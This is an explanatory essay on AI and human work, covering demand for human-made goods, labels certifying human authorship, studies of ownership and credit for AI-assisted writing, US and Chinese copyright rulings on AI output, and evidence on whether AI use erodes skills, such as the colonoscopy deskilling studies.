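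Even if people value human work more, that preference may support a few famous people and hardly anyone else. In 2013 a street vendor in New York sold two small canvases for $30 each, according to Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy*. Both were genuine works by the graffiti artist Banksy, each worth at least $150,000. Buyers could see that a human had made the paintings, but they didn't know it was Banksy, and his name accounted for nearly all the value. Canice Prendergast, an economist who studies the art market, told Chicago Booth that the market has "such little reach outside the richest slice of society".

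A famous name can sell machine-assisted work too. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that an auction of AI art raised $728,784, and that one piece by Refik Anadol accounted for $277,200 (38%) of the total.

The best reply is that stars dominate most where one person's work can serve everybody. A successful novelist can sell one book to a million readers, but a carpenter has to make each chopping board. The Financial Times columnist bought one from a local carpenter, who offered to re-sand it if needed. No celebrity carpenter can do that for a whole country, so there is room for thousands of ordinary ones. Writers and programmers don't have this protection, because their work can be copied for any number of people.

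People who say they would pay more for human work don't necessarily do so. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, the AI label didn't significantly lower offers even among the minority of readers who said they would pay more for human writing. But Open Forum points out that many artists, journalists and writers live on voluntary payments from people who could have read or watched their work for free.

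People may be willing to pay more for human work and still not buy it. Suppose a buyer thinks a human-made picture is worth 100 and an AI one 80, and the AI one costs 1. Buying the AI picture leaves her 79 better off, so she will choose the human one only if it costs less than 21. An artist who needs 60 to cover his costs can't sell to her, though she prefers his work and would pay up to 100 for it if there were no alternative. The extra value she places on human work has to exceed the difference in price, and as AI work gets cheaper, that difference approaches the full amount the artist needs to charge.

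The distribution of income may be a bigger problem than any of these. The household with 81 to spare still had an income of 100. If automation cuts a worker's pay to 19, she can buy what she bought before but has nothing left for a handmade mug. The people with money to spare would then be the owners of the machines, and the Financial Times warns that many people could end up competing to please them. Imas replies that the rich will keep spending because they never tire of exclusive things. That may keep total spending high, but it doesn't make competing for their money any more pleasant.

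Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall but argues that it won't fall to zero. The household's budget gives an idea of how far it could fall. Patel puts wages at about 60% of the economy. If workers originally received all of the 10 the household spent on human-made things and 60% of the 90 it spent on everything else, they received 64 out of every 100. If machines later made everything else with no paid labour, workers would receive only the 26 spent on human-made things. Total wages would have fallen by more than half, even though the human-made sector had grown to more than two and a half times its old size.

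He also limits the argument to rich countries, and told Lichtenberg that the outcome depends on how quickly the change happens. But slow change doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Automation replaced American telephone operators gradually between 1920 and 1940, and Imas told Patel that the operators found other work but at lower pay.

### When buyers can't tell

Everything so far assumes that buyers know which work is human. *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market* (De Cooman, 2023) applies the economics of forgery to the case where they don't. A buyer who can't tell where a work came from bases her offer on the average chance that it is genuine.

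Suppose buyers value human work at 100 and machine work at 20, and a share h of the works on sale is truly human. They will offer

100 × h + 20 × (1 − h) = 20 + 80h

If three-quarters of the works are human-made, buyers offer 80, and a maker with costs of 60 earns 20 on each sale. If half are, buyers offer 60 and he breaks even. If the share falls below half, he loses money on every sale and leaves the market, although buyers would have paid him 100 if they had known his work was human-made.

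His departure lowers the price buyers offer the other makers. Suppose a market has 80 machine works and 80 human ones, and half the human works cost 70 to make while the other half cost 50. Buyers offer 60, so the makers with costs of 70 leave. Only 40 of the remaining 120 works are human, so the offer drops to about 47. The makers with costs of 50 could cover their costs at 60 but not at 47, so they leave too. The economist George Akerlof described the same kind of collapse in 1970, with used cars as his example.

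Real buyers may not be this cautious. Columbia Business School reports that people in a pretest generally couldn't tell human art from AI art, even when they felt strongly that they could. Buyers like these won't lower their offers, because they don't think anyone is fooling them. Prices would take longer to fall, which would help honest makers, but much of the money would go to people passing off machine work as their own.

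### How certificates work

A certificate can prevent the collapse if buyers trust it. If it adds 5 to the costs of the maker who needed 60, he now needs 65. By the same formula, buyers then have to believe that at least 56% of certified works are made by humans. Even that level of trust may be hard to reach, because people selling machine work have a strong incentive to apply too.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. An author registers a book on the Guild's website, declares that a human wrote the text, and signs a licence to use the mark. Readers can look the book up in a public database. The rules allow minor help from AI, such as spelling and grammar checks. The Guild relies mainly on the author's word, backed by the threat of legal action for misusing the trademark. The claim is harder to verify than a free-range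 label on eggs, because an inspector can visit a farm to see whether the hens are outdoors but can't observe how a finished book was written.

Other methods check more directly how a work was made. The Financial Times mentions illustrators who film their creative process for customers, and expects live music to become more popular because audiences can see who is playing. It also mentions a tool for detecting AI-made songs, but says that detectors for writing are still imperfect. A shop can also make a promise about everything it sells. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that the music site Bandcamp banned AI music outright in January 2026, though the ban's effect depends on how well Bandcamp enforces it.

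All these schemes need a definition of human work. De Cooman warns that a rule about origin can't have just two categories. For example, whether Philippe Jaenada's Prix Goncourt novel counts as human-made depends on what he used ChatGPT for. A certificate of human authorship also doesn't measure effort. A thriller that someone wrote in nine days qualifies as easily as one that took nine years, so even a perfect certificate would give slow work no more protection than other human work.

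Without a label that readers trust, writers may try to show they are human through their style. The Financial Times columnist was proud of a sentence written for a book, then noticed that it had a structure AI systems now use all the time. The columnist changed the sentence at the last minute and still isn't sure that was right.

### Portrait painters and weavers

Optimists often cite photography. Before the public saw the daguerreotype in 1839, much of a painter's work was recording how people and places looked. By the 1850s, Parisian studios were producing thousands of photographic portraits. Imas argues in *Someday we will all be artists* that this freed painters to do what a camera couldn't, which led to Impressionism and most of modern art. He adds that more people now make a living as artists, broadly defined, than ever before.

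He also acknowledges that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. Painting survived, but most of those who benefited were not the painters who had lost their customers. A portrait painter who was 40 when the daguerreotype appeared would have been 75 at the time of the first Impressionist exhibition in 1874, and would probably have spent the years between colouring photographs or doing unrelated work.

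One reader of Imas's essay doubts that AI will follow even this pattern. The reader argues that photography automated only the making of likenesses, while AI automates drafting, style and technical fluency, the whole middle of the creative process. The reader expects more people to make art and fewer to gain lasting recognition for it. This could be too pessimistic, but a painter in 1850 could avoid competing with the camera by painting something it couldn't record, such as a dream, and an image generator can now produce a picture of a dream in seconds.

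Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in the cotton trade in the 1820s, but only a few thousand by the 1860s. Their wages had collapsed long before most of them left the trade. Later in the century, the designer William Morris helped revive handmade textiles and furniture, but they were so expensive that mainly the wealthy bought them. Morris, a socialist, is said to have complained that he spent his life "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich".

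Imas thinks this decline was one stage in a longer process. Machine-made cloth replaced handmade cloth because most families had little money and needed shirts. Once people have all the shirts they need, he expects them to pay for the human element again. That is possible, and some people do buy hand-woven scarves. But for several generations the average British family has been able to afford more than enough shirts, and nearly all the shirts it buys are still factory-made. Over the same period, it has spent much more on restaurants, nurseries and physiotherapists.

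## Who owns, and deserves credit for, work made with AI?

Most of Britain's handloom weavers wove yarn that belonged to a merchant, so the merchant owned the cloth. A weaver could still feel that a good length of cloth was his, and he deserved the praise for it. Someone who makes something with AI can ask whether it feels like theirs, whether they deserve praise or blame for it, and whether they have any legal rights to it. The answers depend on different facts, and people arguing about whether a work is "really yours" often switch from one question to another.

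### Signing a postcard

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one card unaided, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 wrote the text for the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words of one of these, chose another from three versions, and used the last unchanged. They then marked on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

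People felt much more ownership of the card they had written unaided than of the other three. They didn't feel reliably more ownership of a card they had edited or picked than of one they had received. But in the website's author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any one of those three cards, and most gave only their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, where people don't feel that they wrote the text but don't name the AI as its author either.

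Seventeen of the 30 participants thought that nobody should have to disclose AI help. Some called the AI a tool, and one wrote, "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered". The experiment took place in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so participants had no settled custom to follow.

The effect depends a good deal on the form people fill in. In a second experiment, 96 people chose the author's name from a menu that included the AI, and 71 of them credited it. Perhaps many people in the first experiment hadn't thought of entering an AI in the author field. Even with the menu, about a quarter left the AI out.

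The same 96 people also received a card supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written it too. This time 79 credited the ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit a human more readily than an AI. However, they report a test statistic of 31.92 for the comparison, and a difference of eight people can't produce a value above 8 on that test. The difference may be real, but it is safer not to rely on it. People also felt slightly more ownership when they thought an AI had written the card than when they thought Sasha had. This fits the comments about tools, since using a tool doesn't take credit from anyone.

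The trip was made up, and the cards would not be sent to any friends. Someone signing a real letter has more to lose by admitting to AI help, so they may be even less likely to mention it.

### Effort, control or voice?

In an MIT study, people who wrote essays with ChatGPT reported feeling less ownership of their work than those who wrote unaided. Researchers have since tried to increase writers' sense of ownership by changing the software.

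In an earlier experiment, Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel of the University of Waterloo required people to write prompts of set lengths, from 3 to 150 words, and found that those who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting AI-written story. Few users would accept a compulsory minimum, so in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026), Joshi and Vogel made short prompts tedious to submit instead. In one version, people had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute. In the other, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Both requirements shrank as the prompt grew and disappeared at 150 words.

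Twenty-nine people used an ordinary button and then both of these versions to get short stories from an AI system. Their ownership scores, from 0 to 100, are averages of their answers to questions about ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection. Another 30 people did the same, but whenever they stopped typing, an AI system suggested a question about the story that they might answer in their prompt. The table gives the median scores.

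| How people submitted the prompt | Words, without suggestions | Ownership, without suggestions | Words, with suggestions | Ownership, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 | 28.3 | 19 | 39.5 |
| Holding the button down | 35 | 41.0 | 155 | 59.1 |
| Moving the slider | 49 | 47.5 | 150.5 | 49.4 |

Both chores led to longer prompts and more ownership than the ordinary button did. Adding the suggestions to the versions with a chore made prompts three or four times as long but did not reliably increase ownership, which should have risen a lot if length were what mattered. Ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding people found the task (a correlation of 0.50 in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second) than to the length of the prompt (0.28 and 0.37). Answering an AI's question probably takes less thought than coming up with the same detail alone.

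This is some evidence that effort makes people feel more ownership. But everyone used the ordinary button first, so they may have felt more ownership later just because they had come to like the task more.

Moving the slider takes effort but gives a person no control over the story. One participant felt "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". But people could also avoid the slider by writing more, which did give them control, so the experiment can't separate the effect of effort from the effect of control. A better test would have everyone submit the same prompt and make only half of them move the slider. The Lego experiment suggests that effort alone might have little effect, since people who built a set and took it apart again didn't reliably bid more for it.

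The evidence for control is also mixed. In the first postcard experiment, people who felt more in control of a card felt more ownership of it, even after Draxler and colleagues accounted for how the card was made. But being able to change 30 words, which is real control, made no reliable difference to ownership. People who already felt a card was theirs may have concluded that they must have been in control.

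In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) studied voice by having 176 people write a business email without AI, a project proposal with a button marked "Ask AI", and a cover letter with a button marked "Ask Emma". Emma was an AI system in the role of a writing coach. Both buttons suggested one sentence at a time, which the writer could accept or ignore. For half the participants, the system first analysed a sample of their writing and then tried to match its style.

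On a seven-point scale, writers' sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. AI had supplied only about 30% of the words, and the writers had asked for every suggestion. Presenting the AI as a coach didn't prevent the drop. Matching the AI's suggestions to the writer's style raised ownership by 0.43 points, even though those writers accepted slightly more AI text.

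Each kind of help went with a different kind of document, so part of the drop may come from how people feel about emails and proposals. The result for style is easier to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random. But only the group with matched style had handed in a writing sample, and contributing it may have made them feel more ownership. Draxler and colleagues collected samples from everyone and told them all that the AI was personalised, but personalised it for only half. They found no difference in ownership, though with only 15 people in each group they could easily have missed one.

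Mental effort currently looks more important than control or voice, but nobody has varied the three separately. In ordinary writing they occur together, because writers control a text and make it sound like themselves by working out what to say.

### Less praise, the same blame

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Even if the cases had been real and the argument brilliant, hardly anyone who knew how the lawyers had produced the brief would have given them credit for its brilliance.

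Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argued in the same year that generative AI produces a general asymmetry of this sort. A person normally deserves praise for a good result only if they brought it about through skill or effort, much as Bradford's theory requires of an achievement, but they can deserve blame for a bad result just by being careless. A lawyer who files an AI's brief without reading it has shown no skill and deserves little praise if it succeeds, but he has been careless and deserves the blame if it turns out to be false.

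This asymmetry is older than AI. People rarely praise a driver for getting home safely, but they blame one who runs a red light. When a task is easy, doing it properly earns little praise, and there is little excuse for doing it badly. AI makes many more tasks easy, which may explain most of the asymmetry.

Checking an AI's work carefully can earn a person some credit for it and reduce their blame for its faults. A lawyer who looks up every case in an AI's brief deserves credit for its reliability, though as its editor rather than its writer, and the checking takes some of the time that the AI was supposed to save. A programmer who tests AI-written code thoroughly but misses an obscure fault deserves less blame than one who never ran the code. Some of the blame may belong to the company that made the AI.

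Earp and colleagues later asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced a helpful or a harmful text without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model personalised by training on that person's own earlier writing. Participants generally gave more credit for a helpful text to users of the personalised model than to users of the standard one, so personalisation seems to restore some of the credit people lose by using AI. The type of model mostly made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the user for a harmful text.

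Research published in 2026 extended this to images. Across two studies, 774 people in Britain looked at identical paintings that the researchers described as made by hand, with a standard image generator, or with a generator personalised to the artist. Personalisation raised the credit people gave the artist for the achievement and made them more willing to call the artist the author. It didn't make them find the picture more beautiful or more readily call it true art. So an artist who trains a model on her own paintings to overcome the dislike of AI art may gain respect without making people admire the picture more.

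It is harder to say whether she deserves the extra credit. The model can imitate her style only because she spent years developing it. But if her nephew, who can't draw, typed the same prompt on her computer, he would get much the same picture, and it would owe just as much to her years of practice. This suggests that people are really crediting her for the paintings that trained the model, and she deserves that credit whether or not she ever types a prompt. The violin virtuoso, by contrast, has to use her skill each time she plays.

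### Why copyright ignores hard work

Copyright is the legal right to control who copies, sells or adapts a work. The way US copyright law treats effort comes largely from a dispute about telephone directories. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had compiled a directory of its customers. Feist, a publisher of larger directories, copied the listings, including some false entries that Rural had put in to catch copiers.

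In 1991 the Supreme Court decided for Feist, rejecting the theory that "sweat of the brow" is enough for copyright. It required originality instead: the work must be the author's own and show at least some creativity. Listing people alphabetically shows none. The standard is so low that a poem written in ten seconds easily meets it, but a list of facts that took ten years to compile may not. Although this can seem unfair to the compiler, protecting labour alone would let the first person to collect a set of facts stop others from copying them, and the purpose of copyright under the American constitution is to promote knowledge.

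The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't make a person the author of the output. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and the Office thinks a prompt is mainly a set of ideas. It compares the user to someone who commissions a sculpture and doesn't become its author by giving the sculptor detailed suggestions.

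The Office illustrated this by prompting Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini filled in those details, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

Writing hundreds of prompts doesn't strengthen a person's claim to copyright in the result. Under the Feist decision, time and effort don't count toward copyright, and the US Copyright Office considers each new prompt another roll of the dice. One group had told the Office that repeatedly prompting until the result is right is like continuing to dab at a canvas. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compared it instead to walking into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finding one, which wouldn't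 make him its author. The Office agreed with Gervais.

His comparison works well for someone who types one prompt and picks a result they like. It is less convincing for someone who works out what is wrong with each picture and asks for a change, since a visitor to a gallery can't ask for changes to the pictures. The rule also seems hard on such people when a tourist's careless snapshot can get copyright. The Office replies that a photographer controls how the picture turns out by choosing the angle, the camera's position and the exposure. That is certainly true of a wildlife photographer, but many tourists just point their phones.

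Using AI to assist with a work doesn't affect copyright in what the person creates, and they can also have rights in how they select, arrange or modify AI material. The US Copyright Office registered a comic book called *Zarya of the Dawn*, but the registration covered only its text and the arrangement of words and pictures, because Midjourney had generated the pictures. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that included AI material. A daughter who wrote a eulogy and had AI fix the grammar would own her speech, but she would probably own nothing in a eulogy that AI wrote from a name and two dates.

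An AI company can't create copyright by contract. Draxler and colleagues note that OpenAI gave users full rights over the text GPT-3 produced, but if nobody is legally the author of that text, OpenAI had no copyright to give them.

The Copyright Office has promised to keep monitoring the technology, according to the Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Its conclusion about prompts is the most likely to change, because the Office says it might decide differently if users gained enough control over the details of AI output.

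### The machine as author

The best-known American court case has limited relevance to ordinary users of AI. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*, he applied to register the picture with the machine as its only author and himself as the owner of the copyright. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court agreed in 2023 that copyright requires a human author.

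An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case. The refusal therefore stands, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out that the Court could still consider the requirement of a human author in future.

Thaler had said the machine worked on its own, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. Jason Allen's case is a better test of that question. The Copyright Office refused to register his prize-winning Midjourney picture after he wouldn't give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, and he sued in September 2024.

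China has come closer to rewarding prompts. A man named Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, and a blogger later used the portrait to illustrate a poem. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided that the picture was Li's work, because he had used his own creative judgement in choosing and adjusting the prompts and settings. It awarded him 500 yuan, or about $70. But in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect AI images of a butterfly-shaped children's chair, because the person claiming them couldn't show enough original input in how they were made. Keeping a record of how an AI picture was made could therefore help someone claim ownership of it in China.

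The American and Chinese approaches disagree about what a prompt can control, but neither treats hard work as enough.

### When feeling, credit and rights come apart

Jason Allen clearly feels that the picture is his. Creative Bloq's *US copyright report finally provides clarity on AI art* reports that he was upset about people "stealing" it. He also deserves some credit for the long search that led to it. But in the Copyright Office's view, he has no copyright in the picture Midjourney generated, so he can't use copyright to stop someone from printing it on a mug.

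When an employed programmer writes a feature by hand, it may feel like hers and she deserves the praise, but American law treats her employer as the author of work she does as part of her job. If she prompts an AI system to write it instead, she still deserves the blame if she ships it without testing it. Her employer, however, may have no copyright in the code if the Copyright Office's reasoning about AI-generated pictures also applies to code.

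The feeling of ownership is the easiest of these for a software company to change. A writing assistant that matches a person's style might make a cover letter feel more like theirs, even if they write no more of it. Suppose the assistant drafts a sentence that sounds exactly like a job applicant but says he has five years' experience when he has three. If he accepts it, he may well feel that he wrote it, but the interviewer will hold him responsible for it whether or not it sounds like him.

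## How could using AI erode a skill, and what would show it?

The interviewer could also ask the job applicant to write a letter on the spot, without the assistant. If he writes it badly, she won't know why from the letter alone. The cause could be skill atrophy, if he wrote well three years ago, or never-skilling, if an assistant has drafted his letters since he was at school. Or he may still write as well as ever and be having a bad morning. Researchers who study AI and skill have the same difficulty, and many of their experiments measure something other than atrophy.

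### What practice does

People lose skills that they stop using. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on how people performed after a period without using a skill. After about 6.5 months, they had lost on average half of the accuracy they gained in training, and after about 13 months, half of the speed. These figures cover only skills with a physical component, so reciting the steps of a recipe wouldn't count (Tatel, 2023, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the research). The hard part of programming or writing is mental, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a programmer or a writer might lose.

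Cognitive skills may fade faster than manual ones. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on pilots found that automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a group of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

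A fairly small amount of practice may prevent the loss. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, Joosten, Hillemans and colleagues (2022) had 38 people, mostly medical students, learn to tie a surgical knot with keyhole instruments in a training box. They then randomly assigned half to practise for at least 30 minutes every two weeks and half to stop. After six months, the median time for those who stopped had risen from 196 seconds to 309, and they made about three times as many errors. Those who kept practising took 189 seconds, slightly less than at the start. Nearly everyone in the group told to stop broke the rules by warming up before the tests, so they had probably lost more skill than the results show.

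Practice also teaches more when people have to produce the answer themselves. In an experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006), students read a short passage and then either read it again or tried to recall it. Five minutes later, those who had read it twice remembered slightly more. A week later, they remembered 42% of it, while those who had practised recalling it remembered 56%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites this research as evidence that easier practice can improve performance now without producing the best retention. A programmer who reads a correct function written by AI is in much the same position as the students who read the passage twice, and may find the code clear but struggle to write such a function herself.

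Mistakes also give people useful information. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) lists revising mistakes among the things that learning a skill requires, and the logic puzzles in its experiment show why. People had to put six objects in order using five clues. After a wrong attempt, they found out how many objects were in the right place but not which ones. Six objects can be ordered in 720 ways, but if someone learns that four are right, the other two must be swapped, which leaves only 15 possibilities. The person can also go back to the clues, find the one they misread and perhaps avoid the same mistake in the next puzzle. Someone who asks for the answer gets this puzzle right but doesn't find out what they were doing wrong.

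Recalling, producing and correcting answers takes patience, which quick answers from AI may reduce. Trattner mentions randomised experiments in mathematics and reading in which people persisted less after brief help from AI. People who give up sooner get less practice at these skills.

People may not notice that they are learning less. Matthew Fisher and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had searched the internet for explanations then rated their ability to explain unrelated topics more highly. A fluent explanation from AI may well have a similar effect, since it is easy to think you can explain something because you understood someone else's explanation. Margondai and colleagues report that people often decide what to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own minds, and someone who thinks she could still do a task alone has no obvious reason to practise it.

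### How slowly a skill might fade

A simple model gives a sense of the timescale. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them for writing or programming. Suppose a person's skill starts at 100. Each month she loses 2% of whatever skill she has, and a full month's practice adds 2 points:

skill next month = 0.98 × skill this month + 2 × p

Here p is the share of her usual practice that she still does. With full practice, she loses 2 points a month and gains 2, so she stays at 100. If she hands four fifths of the work to AI, p is 0.2 and she gains only 0.4 points a month. Her skill falls to 98.4 after one month and about 83 after a year. It keeps falling towards 20, where the 0.4 points she gains each month equal the 2% she loses.

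| Practice she keeps | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 97 | 89 | 65 | 50 |
| A fifth | 95 | 83 | 44 | 20 |
| None | 94 | 78 | 30 | 0 |

The result depends heavily on the rate of loss. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept between 60% and 76% of their improvement after a year, depending on the measure, which is a loss of roughly 2–4% a month. Losing half in 6.5 months, as in the meta-analysis, is closer to 10% a month. If she lost 10% a month and full practice added 10 points a month, cutting practice by four fifths would leave her at about 43 after a year, instead of the 83 at the slower rate. But new learners probably forget a skill faster than people who have practiced it for twenty years.

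The model may also underestimate how well small amounts of practice maintain a skill. Joosten's participants trained for nine hours in two weeks, then kept their skill with as little as half an hour every two weeks, an eighteenth of that pace. In the model, work done with AI also provides no practice. If checking the AI's work were worth half as much practice as doing it, the skill of the person who delegates four fifths of her work would be at about 91 after a year and falling toward 60.

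Even so, the model shows why an hour-long experiment can't detect atrophy. The person who delegates four fifths of her work loses 1.6 points in the first month. If she works 160 hours that month, she loses a hundredth of a point per hour, and how well she slept would change her score on any realistic test by far more than that. When people do worse without AI at the end of a short experiment, they have usually failed to learn something new, as in a trial where programmers used an unfamiliar library called Trio, or they are temporarily making less effort. Both matter, but neither is the loss of a skill built over years.

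### What a convincing study would need

To find out whether AI erodes translators' skill, for example, researchers should recruit people who already translate well, since beginners have little skill to lose, and test them all without AI at the start. Otherwise a poor score at the end could come from someone who was never very good.

The researchers should then randomly choose which translators use AI for most of their work and which continue without it. If the translators chose for themselves, those already bored with translating might be keener to use AI and might have got worse anyway. The experiment has to last for months, because in the model the gap between the groups is only 5 points after three months, which a small study could easily miss, but 17 after a year.

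At the end, everyone translates new texts without AI, because, as Trattner points out, reusing old material may test only whether people remember it. He also warns against comparing someone's work with and without AI on the same day, because this measures how useful the tool is at that moment rather than how much skill they have lost by using it. If the AI users score lower than the other group, they may have got worse, or both groups may have improved and the AI users less so. Comparing each group's final scores with its scores on the test at the start shows which happened.

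The researchers should also test people again after they have worked without AI for a while. A translator who is used to AI catching her mistakes may have stopped checking her work. If she is back to normal in a few days, she had probably fallen into a bad habit rather than lost the skill. A slow recovery is harder to interpret, because she may be relearning the skill.

Joosten and colleagues came close to this design, but they studied beginners, and their study did not involve AI. Running such a study with AI in a real workplace would be much harder, since few employers would forbid half their translators to use it for a year.

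### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that using AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. In roughly three months before the change, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). In the three months after it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

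This study meets several of the requirements. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. The study had a baseline and tested the doctors' unaided skill in their real work. But all the doctors got the AI, and only the days they used it were random. There was no comparison group of doctors who never had it, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The study also covered only a few months of use and didn't test the doctors again after taking the AI away.

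Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months.

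The later patients differed too. They were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall remained. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably also differed in ways this adjustment didn't cover. She also points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel wall.

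Much of the fall came from the five women in the group, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. People who do unusually well for a few months tend to do worse in the next few, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this regression to the mean could explain the large falls at the two centres that started with the highest rates.

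Margondai and colleagues report another criticism, that the secondary outcomes didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% wasn't statistically significant, but it is almost the same proportion as the drop in the main result, so the criticism is weaker than it sounds for this outcome. The criticism is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because doctors found about 0.06 per examination in both periods.

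A less discussed result is that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations when using the AI, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. They may have got worse, with the AI making up for only part of the decline. But detection would also have fallen, both with and without AI, if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed. Once other factors are taken into account, the gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't settle whether the doctors' skill declined.

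Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping, and that habit could carry over to days when it is off. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may focus less on spotting growths and more on other things, such as seeing the whole bowel wall. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues fairly describe their study as "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling in doctors.

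A later Norwegian trial added the test that the Polish study lacked. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate after AI differed reliably from its rate before.

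Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. The result for the experienced doctors is hard to reconcile with a lasting drop as large as the Polish one, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one. But AI hadn't helped these doctors, and some may have paid little attention to it, which would make them unlikely to lose skill by relying on it. The trial also had no group that never used AI, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase.

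A Japanese study, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), followed 53 doctors over three years and suggests something similar. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors might have improved over three years anyway, so AI could have slowed their progress without causing a visible decline.

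### When people keep what they learned

People can also learn things from AI that they retain when they work without it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers, some of whom got an AI system that suggested replies during live chats. Workers with the AI resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained the most (Tsipursky, 2026, *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*). When the system went down, workers who had been using it kept some of the improvement.

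These outages showed how workers performed in their real jobs without AI, and they are fairly good evidence against the idea that AI always makes people worse at working alone. But the workers who gained most were those with the most to learn, so we can infer little about whether an expert would decline. Tsipursky suggests that the workers learned because they could revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and then handle the next case. That is plausible, though the study didn't test it. If it is true, a support worker who sends every suggestion unread would learn much less.

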